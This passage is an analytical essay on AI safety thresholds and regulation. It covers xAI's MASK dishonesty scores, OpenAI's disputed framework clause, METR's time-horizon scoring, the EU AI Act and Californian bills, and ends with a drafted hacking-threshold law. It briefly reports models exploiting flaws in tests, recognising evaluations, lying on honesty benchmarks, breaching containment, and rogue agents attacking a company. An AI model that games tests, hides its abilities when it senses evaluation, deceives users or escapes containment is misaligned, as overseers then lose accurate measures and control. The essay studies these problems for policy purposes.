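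Two later models have results on another version, MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. Grok 4.5 scored 0.67 per cent. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives 1.90 per cent, and five days after the card's first date xAI added a note that it had corrected its MASK result.

| Model | Date of card | Version of MASK | Dishonesty rate | Was the 50% line in force? |
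|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | Original | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | Original | 71.9% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | Original | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | Original | 63% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November 2025 | Original | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November 2025 | Original | 46% | Yes |
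| Grok 4.20, one agent | 7 April 2026 | Modified | 27% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, several agents | 7 April 2026 | None | No result | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | Rectified | 0.67% | No |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Rectified | 1.90% | No |

Both the model and the scoring method changed as the dishonesty rate fell from 27 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Suppose a model gives 430 false answers to 1,000 questions, and 400 of them are obvious role-play. The new scoring doesn't count those 400, so the model's dishonesty rate falls from 43 to 3 per cent even though its answers are the same. To separate the two effects, xAI needed to score an old model by the new method or a new model by the old one, but the cards contain neither comparison.

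The new scoring is defensible. An actor who says on stage that he is the king of Denmark isn't lying, and arguably neither is a model when everyone can see it is playing a part. But someone has to decide when the role-play is obvious. In the heater example, a customer who asks whether the product is safe may not know that the manufacturer has told the model to play a salesman.

### What happened to the line

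xAI replaced the framework in December 2025. The new version, by xAI (2025), kept the criterion word for word, although Grok Code Fast 1 had clearly exceeded it in the meantime. xAI also said that the new framework complied with California's law on frontier AI, known as SB 53.

The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 omits the line. It refers to thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins without giving numbers for them, and says the final decision also reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". In the Grok 4.5 card two weeks later, xAI described the MASK result as a release indicator rather than a pass-or-fail test.

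It is hard to argue that xAI adopted the rectified scoring to get under the threshold, since it had already dropped the threshold. The modified test of April 2026 is a little more suspicious because the threshold was still in force, but Grok 4.1 had already passed the original test.

The loss of the numbers matters more for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5 per cent on a test of practical virology, on which xAI had earlier put the score of human experts at 22.1 per cent. xAI called the model's knowledge "sub-threshold". The following month it said that Grok 4.6, which scored 67.4 per cent, was below the safety thresholds in the June framework. The framework doesn't state those thresholds, so a reader can't tell how far below them the model was, or whether a score of 100 per cent would have crossed them.

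In its 2025 frameworks, xAI also set a limit on how often its models should answer restricted questions about biology and chemistry, at less than 5 per cent. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported that its filter missed 3 per cent of direct biology requests, but 20 per cent when the person asking also tried to trick it. xAI didn't specify in the framework whether the limit covered attempts to trick the system. A request that gets past the filter isn't necessarily answered, because the model may still refuse. xAI developed the set of questions for its own use, so outsiders couldn't easily repeat the test as they could with MASK.

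### Intent, and what outsiders could see

The six original MASK results are far too few to show bunching, and one is from the day xAI announced the line. They do look a little like the results in the bunching studies, with four between 43 and 49 per cent, none between 50 and 60, and two well above the line. But the two high results count against gaming, because xAI released those models anyway and published the results. It could have withheld the results, changed the test before publishing them, or restored the honesty instruction.

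The record fits several explanations. xAI may have cared little about the criterion and released whatever was ready. The people who wrote the framework may not have been the people who decided on releases. Or xAI may have thought the criterion was poor and that nobody would mind. Model cards can't show which explanation is right, because they report what the company measured and not why it released the models.

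xAI missed its own target, and outsiders could see this only because the target was a number. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post, pointed out that 71.9 per cent was above the limit and that xAI hadn't directly acknowledged breaking its framework. The writer needed only to compare two published figures. Under the 2026 framework, a critic would have to argue that xAI's overall judgment was wrong without seeing most of the evidence behind it.

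The same post also argued that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning a model that causes a disaster by pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. If so, xAI's threshold was easy to check but of little use. MASK could fail a safe model for telling half-truths on behalf of an imaginary employer, and pass one that deceives people when it matters. I think the criticism is largely right about the 50 per cent limit, which lets a model lie on almost half the questions. It's less convincing as an argument against measuring honesty at all, since people who supervise a model have to rely partly on what it tells them.

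A test result can also be wrong without anyone gaming it. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI disclosed that some results in its earlier cards, on how often its models refused harmful requests, came from English prompts alone, although it had meant to test several languages. Readers of those cards had no way to know this. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. They may learn to do this without their developer intending it, whereas a car needed special software to detect an emissions test. In xAI's audits, Grok 4.20 stated that it was being tested in about 9 per cent of cases, and xAI noted that it may have recognised other tests without saying so.

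### A dispute about one clause

The case closest to creative compliance involves GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity, one of the levels in its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the framework required at that level, and that this violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

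OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model with High cyber capability also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without supervision. The company admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

The two readings give the same answer for most models:

| High cyber capability? | Long-range autonomy? | Safeguards required on The Midas Project's reading? | On OpenAI's reading? |
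|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They disagree only about the third row, where OpenAI placed GPT-5.3-Codex. On OpenAI's reading, the company could openly accept that the model was High without owing the extra safeguards. The argument was about what crossing the threshold required, so a more precise cyber test wouldn't have settled it.

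OpenAI's reading has some logic. A model that can hack but can't work alone for long is less likely to carry out an attack that nobody asked for, so it may make sense to reserve some precautions for models that can do both. But under this reading, those precautions also depend on whether the model has long-range autonomy, which OpenAI again judges for itself.

A tax adviser who finds a favourable reading of a law is interpreting someone else's wording, whereas OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence it benefited from. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, partly so that drafters don't benefit from being vague, and there is a fair case for treating safety frameworks the same way. The dispute doesn't prove that OpenAI left the wording vague on purpose, and it may have been a drafting mistake. Unless a court or regulator rules on the question, OpenAI's reading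 remains untested, like an adviser's claim that a tax scheme is "perfectly legal" before anyone has challenged it.

### One model, three readings

Even if everyone agreed on the wording of a threshold, a model's measured capability could depend on how testers score unusual results. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR didn't consider the figures robust.

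To see how cheating can make such a difference, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It completes 40 legitimately, fails 35, and passes the other 25 by exploiting a flaw in the test.

| Treatment of the 25 cheated attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 of 100, or 40% |
| Leave them out | 40 of 75, or 53% |
| Count them as successes | 65 of 100, or 65% |

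The model completes fewer than half the tasks under the first scoring method and more than half under the other two, so its time horizon is shorter than these tasks under the first method and longer under the others. If success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in scoring can change the time horizon by many hours.

A hypothetical framework might require extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of 40 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below that threshold if its time horizon were estimated at 11.3 hours, and well above it at 71 or 270 hours. A developer could choose the lowest estimate without falsifying anything or testing the model badly.

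The developer would also have a respectable argument for counting cheating as a failure, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, and an employer who wanted the work done would judge the attempt the same way. For safety, though, the ability to find and exploit a flaw that the testers overlooked is itself worrying, and scoring it as a failure makes the model look weaker than it is. The right score depends on the threshold's purpose, so the framework should specify how to treat cheating before anyone runs the test. Otherwise, the developer can wait for the results and then justify the method that suits it.

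Weak elicitation is a simpler way to get a low score, and an outsider who sees only the score can't detect it. xAI has a better record here than on MASK. It removed its safeguards before testing for dangerous knowledge, so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. It also tested Grok Code Fast 1 for those abilities with tools such as search, because it expected the model to do better with them. These choices suggest that xAI wasn't only trying to get low scores.

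### Crossing a line on purpose

Developers have also applied stricter safeguards before they knew that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution. In the dispute about that model, the Midas Project could point to a missed duty only because OpenAI had chosen the higher class when it might have argued for the lower one.

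In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In September it declared that Astra had reached it, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers always rate their models below the threshold.

If a developer must apply safeguards only after proving that a model is dangerous, a weak test that finds nothing saves it money. Such a test is less useful if safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, because a weak test can't show this. The second rule helps only if someone is prepared to say that a test was too weak, and under a voluntary framework that person usually works for the developer.

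The reasons to stay below a threshold are mostly commercial. Crossing one can delay a release, keep paying customers from using the model and require expensive security, while a competitor with a looser framework sells a similar model without those constraints. As with the hostels, the temptation should be greatest when a model is only slightly over the threshold. A developer would find it harder to deny that a model was dangerous if outsiders could soon see what it could do.

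Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold also has benefits for the developer. It protects the developer if something goes wrong, because having called the model safe would look far worse. It may reassure governments and the developer's own staff. It also advertises the model, since a company that says its model is too good at hacking for general release is telling customers and investors that the model is very capable. And a declaration adds little burden if the developer has already built the safeguards for an earlier model, or if the framework's wording lets it omit some of them.

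So a declared crossing is good evidence that a developer sometimes accepts burdens it could have tried to avoid, but it is weak evidence about the cases closest to the threshold. Those cases are also the hardest to count, because developers announce the thresholds their models cross, but outsiders can't distinguish a model that crossed one and got a low reading from a model that never came close. A clean record also proves little when the developer can rewrite the framework between releases, as xAI did eight days before Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5.

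## How can a bright line for AI be combined with a judgment clause?

xAI could drop its own threshold because xAI had written it. A lawmaker can prevent that by putting a threshold in a statute, but some dangerous models may still fall below the number. One remedy is a hybrid design like Montana's speed law. The European Union has written a detailed version of this for AI.

### The European presumption

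The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must test the models for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the Act's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though people often describe this threshold as the test itself.

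The underlying test is therefore a standard, and the threshold mostly determines who has to make the argument. A provider whose model is above the threshold must show that the model is an exception, while the Commission must usually show that a model below it belongs in the group.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition or learning that it will meet it, so a developer planning a very large run may have to report before the run ends. The provider can attach arguments for an exception. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it may argue that the model is less capable than the leading ones or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end when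 it tells the provider. A provider therefore gains no time by filing a weak argument, whereas a taxpayer using a tax avoidance scheme keeps the money until somebody challenges it.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative, or after an alert from a scientific panel. It has to consider the criteria in an annex to the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* starts with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute and the kinds of input and output the model handles, and later includes test results and the number of users. The annex gives these criteria no weights, and the lack of weights was one of the Montana court's complaints about the old speed law.

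Several of these criteria measure size, and a small model trained on a larger model's outputs may score low on all of them. The Commission would then have to rely mainly on the small model's test results or its users to designate it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also says that models below the threshold may pose systemic risk through reach, scalability or scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools or work through long tasks. So designation could in principle cover all four gaps in a compute count.

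Read literally, the Act requires the provider of a highly capable model to notify the Commission even if training took less than 10^25 FLOP, because the model meets the capability condition. But the Commission's FAQ explains that condition in terms of the compute threshold. A provider whose model is below the threshold could easily conclude that it has nothing to report, and the Commission would then have to find the model on its own.

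### The powers in use

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, including fines that PPC Land puts at up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the first formal requests for information followed on 29 August. Some concerned the safety and security of models, and others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. A provider that answers falsely risks a fine, and if the answers are inadequate, the Commission can test the model.

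The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in November 2026, says that the panel contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment. It mentions no alert or designation, which is weak evidence that there had been none. If so, the Commission was not necessarily timid, because many leading models are above 10^25 FLOP anyway and it has had less need to consider models below that threshold.

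The regulator may struggle to use the judgment clause when it needs to. The evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* complains that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify compute figures and test results. The panel's 60 experts should help, as should the secure whistleblower channel described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026). An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a model just below the threshold is unusually capable.

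### A code with no fixed capability line

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, or by other adequate means. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a framework based mainly on the code might look like. The developer in this example defines its own risk tiers, including at least one that its current models have not reached, and describes the safeguards for each.

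METR's tier for cyberattacks covers a model that could carry out damaging attacks by itself for no more than human experts would cost. METR adds a numerical threshold, which requires the model to solve, with 50 per cent reliability, challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. This makes the tier more like a rule, but METR notes that the code doesn't prescribe these tiers, so a developer could set an easier one.

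The example is stricter about versions. It quotes Commission guidelines under which anything the provider later develops from the same large training run is part of the same model's lifecycle, so a developer can't escape the rules by renaming a further-trained version. METR also adds light tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) doubles, after each stage of later training, and before the model gets new tools.

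### California's two conditions

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe the final text, it would have covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The first American chip rule also had two conditions, and Nvidia avoided the rule by not meeting one of them.

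Here a developer could have escaped the law without doing anything. Suppose a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations costs 120 million dollars. If the price of computing falls by a quarter, the same run costs 90 million and the law no longer covers it. The legislature may have wanted this, since it keeps smaller companies outside the law, but the model is as capable as before.

An earlier draft, from May 2024, had a catch-all that also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Each developer would have had to judge its own model by common benchmarks, without any official having to designate it.

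This clause would have closed several gaps in the compute count, but because its standard was fixed at 2024, it would have covered more models over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year, a model could match the 2024 standard with 3.7 × 10^24 operations by 2027 and about 4 × 10^23 by 2029. The clause would then cover companies its drafters did not have in mind. The final text omitted the clause.

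California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later training towards it. It gives no official the power to designate models below that threshold. Only large frontier developers, defined as those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue, must publish and follow a safety framework.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used a narrower clause to cover some models below its compute threshold. The clause applied to models distilled from a covered model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. A clause like this is easier to apply than a test of similar performance, but it misses developers that save as much compute by other methods.

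| Design | Line | Reach below it | Way out above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Designation by the Commission | Provider proves an exception |
| EU code, in METR's example | Tiers the developer defines | Developer must look for further risks | Lighter duties for some safer or weaker models |
| SB 1047, May 2024 draft | 10^26 operations | Any model of similar performance | Developer judges that performance is lower |
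| SB 1047, final text | 10^26 operations and $100 million | None based on performance | Lower training cost |
| SB 53, as enacted | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the framework duty | None | Revenue below the line |

### Duties that follow the company

A law could also attach some duties to the company, as SB 53's revenue test suggests, and apply them to everything the company develops. The company could not then avoid those duties by splitting a training run. It also could not avoid them by keeping a large teacher model in-house and selling only its student, because it would owe the duties for both. Many precautions, such as security against theft and protection for whistleblowers, also make more sense for a whole company than for one model.

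A company can game a revenue threshold, but usually not for long. Suppose the duties start at 500 million dollars of revenue and cost 3 million a year, and the company makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. It gains by holding its revenue at 500 million only if its revenue would otherwise have been less than 515 million. A company whose revenue grows by half each year passes through that range in about a month. It might still delay some invoices until January, the kind of timing change that Slemrod expects people to make first.

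The bigger problem with a revenue threshold is that it can miss developers of leading models. A start-up with billions from investors and almost no customers could train such a model while its revenue is far below the threshold, so spending on research or computing would be a better measure. But a test based on size alone would also cover large companies that don't develop advanced models, such as supermarkets. The rule would also need to require that the company develops advanced models, and defining those would again take a threshold based on compute or capability.

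I think security, reporting and governance duties should apply to the company, while release safeguards should apply to individual models. A mistake about one model's score would then matter less, because the company would still have to report incidents and show officials its test results.

### Principles first and rules later

With all these designs, a lawmaker also has to decide how much to settle now. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" with a rule that requires a particular test protocol. In their view, rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that isn't sure what conduct would serve its aim, but they cost more to enforce. The right mix can differ between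 requirements and change over time.

They recommend starting with principles and having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers comply, while governments urgently build up their capacity. They think the law should probably become more rule-based as practice matures, but accept that some requirements could already be rules.

Kaplow's cost analysis supports part of this. Few companies train the most advanced models, so each rule would apply to few cases, and a protocol written today might be obsolete before it had been used enough to justify the expense of writing it. The companies can also afford legal advice, which fits one of Schuett and colleagues' seven assumptions, that developers can handle uncertainty.

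Two of the other assumptions seem to conflict. One is that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and the other is that they are better placed to assess a company's practices than to write detailed rules. Both can be true, since an official who couldn't design a hacking test may still notice that a developer gave its model only one attempt at each task. But she needs access to the test and time to examine it. The British accounting panel hardly used the broad principles available to it, so they had little effect.

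Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, so they ask for close oversight. The mismatch affects the later stage too. If today's industry practice becomes tomorrow's rule, a developer has a reason to establish a cheap practice now. The regulator therefore needs its own evidence about which tests work before it turns them into law. Schuett and colleagues say that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if people contest their assumptions. The assumption about assessing company practices looks the most vulnerable while the evaluation unit in Brussels is so small.

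### Clauses that widen and clauses that excuse

Judgment clauses can help either the regulator or the developer. Some widen a duty, like the Commission's power to designate models. Others let a developer out of a duty, like the provider's right to argue for an exception. The Commission's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP can do both because it is only indicative. A model above it may exceptionally not count as general-purpose, and one below it may still count.

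The difference matters because a widening clause usually takes effect only if an official acts, while an excusing clause may take effect without anyone acting. METR's example contains two excusing clauses of this kind. A model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" needs no outside evaluators and is exempt from the assessment otherwise required every six months. A developer also needn't apply the strong security measures to a model less capable than one anybody can download.

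There is a good reason for each exception. Repeating an expensive test on a slightly weaker copy of a tested model wastes effort, and a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. But somebody has to decide whether two models are similarly safe, and the developer has most of the evidence. The security exception also covers more models as other companies publish stronger ones, even if the developer does nothing.

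The EU's exception is safer because the developer must prove that it qualifies, and the duties apply until the Commission decides. An unclear condition can let the developer decide for itself whether a duty applies, as when OpenAI relied on its own reading of its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex. A drafter who wants an exception should therefore require the developer to apply for it.

### A threshold drafted as an example

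Suppose a lawmaker wants safeguards on models that could help attackers break into computers. An independent body keeps a secret collection of hacking tasks and draws 200 of them for each test. The law might read as follows:

1. A developer must apply the listed safeguards before it releases a model that scores 40 per cent or more on the test.
2. If a model scores 30 per cent or more at any time, the developer must tell the regulator within two weeks and obtain an outside test before release.
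3. Testers must switch off the model's safeguards, give it the tools listed in the annex and allow ten attempts at each task. A task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, even by exploiting a flaw in the test.
4. A model's score is the highest that any version or mode of it has reached. Versions developed from the same original training run count as one model.
5. The regulator chooses the outside tester. The tester chooses the version and may test it again after release.
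6. If a model, or a set of models offered together, scores below 40 per cent but helps attackers about as much as a model at 40 per cent, the regulator may require the same safeguards. It must publish its reasons, and the order applies only from its date.

Clause 3 matters because a model's score depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving any given task on each attempt scores about 5 per cent with one attempt. With ten independent attempts, if solving a task once is enough, it scores 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. A law that specified the test but not the number of attempts would let the developer choose between those results.

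Clause 4 deals with luck in test scores. On a fresh set of 200 tasks, a model whose true rate is 42 per cent scores below 40 per cent about a quarter of the time. A developer that took three such tests and reported the lowest score would have about a 60 per cent chance of a pass. If the highest score counts, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. However, a model with a true rate of 38 per cent, tested three times, reaches 40 per cent at least once about two-thirds of the time. Clause 4 therefore catches some models whose true rate is below the line, which gives honest developers a reason to test less often. The law would therefore also have to fix a minimum number of tests.

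The five responses to the hostel rule now look like this:

| Response | What stops it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model that is worse at hacking | Nothing, since the lawmaker wants this | Defenders lose a useful tool |
| Stop at 39 per cent | Outside testing from 30 per cent, and clause 6 | The regulator may decide not to act |
| Split the ability between two models | Clause 4 if they share a training run, otherwise clause 6 | Users can combine models from different companies |
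| Change the measurement | Fixed elicitation, the highest score and the outside tester | The method ages, and a model may recognise the test and do badly |
| Argue that the line doesn't apply | No exemption for coding models or models with little autonomy | Disputes about what counts as a release or a version |

The fourth row is the most worrying. A fixed method is easy to check, but after a year users may have better tools than the ones in the annex, and the official score will then understate what the model can do for them. The regulator could update the annex every six months. It could also let the outside tester try any method and treat the result as evidence for the judgment under clause 6, while still using the fixed method to decide whether a model crosses the line.

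The last row also has a gap, because models can do harm before release. Uuk mentions the attack on the AI company Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents. METR's example framework avoids this gap by requiring some security measures before a developer builds a model that reaches the tier. It then requires identity checks on users before outside deployment. The draft could do the same at 30 per cent.

### What the judgment clause costs

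Clause 6 is hardest on small developers. Suppose the safeguards cost 2 million dollars and a lawyer puts the chance of an order at 5 per cent. The expected cost is 100,000 dollars, which a large company would hardly notice. But a start-up with 3 million dollars left has to plan for the whole 2 million, so its investors may ask it to stay well below the line, like the more cautious hostel owners.

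The regulator could promise not to use the clause on models that score below 20 per cent. Such a promise is less risky for AI than for tax, because developers can't control a model's abilities so precisely. But the promise would have to lapse if the test went out of date.

Judgment also exposes the regulator to pressure, as reports of hurried H200 approvals suggest. The Commission could face a different kind of pressure, because most leading developers are American and Uuk reports that Brussels is seeking a global agreement on AI. The Commission may not want a public fight over a model legally below the line.

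Publishing reasons helps only when the regulator acts, because outsiders see nothing if it quietly decides not to. Article 52 has the same weakness, because under it the Commission "may" designate a model after an alert from the panel. A better clause would require the regulator to publish a reply to every alert within, say, 60 days, with its reasons if it refuses to act and with trade secrets removed.

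The draft also needs an exemption for models whose hacking ability has been reduced. Clause 4 keeps the old score, so a developer gets no credit for removing that ability. A seventh clause could exempt a later version if the outside tester finds that it scores below 30 per cent on new tasks. Because this is ten points below the 40 per cent threshold for being covered, a model whose true rate is still 38 per cent would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being exempted by luck on a single test.
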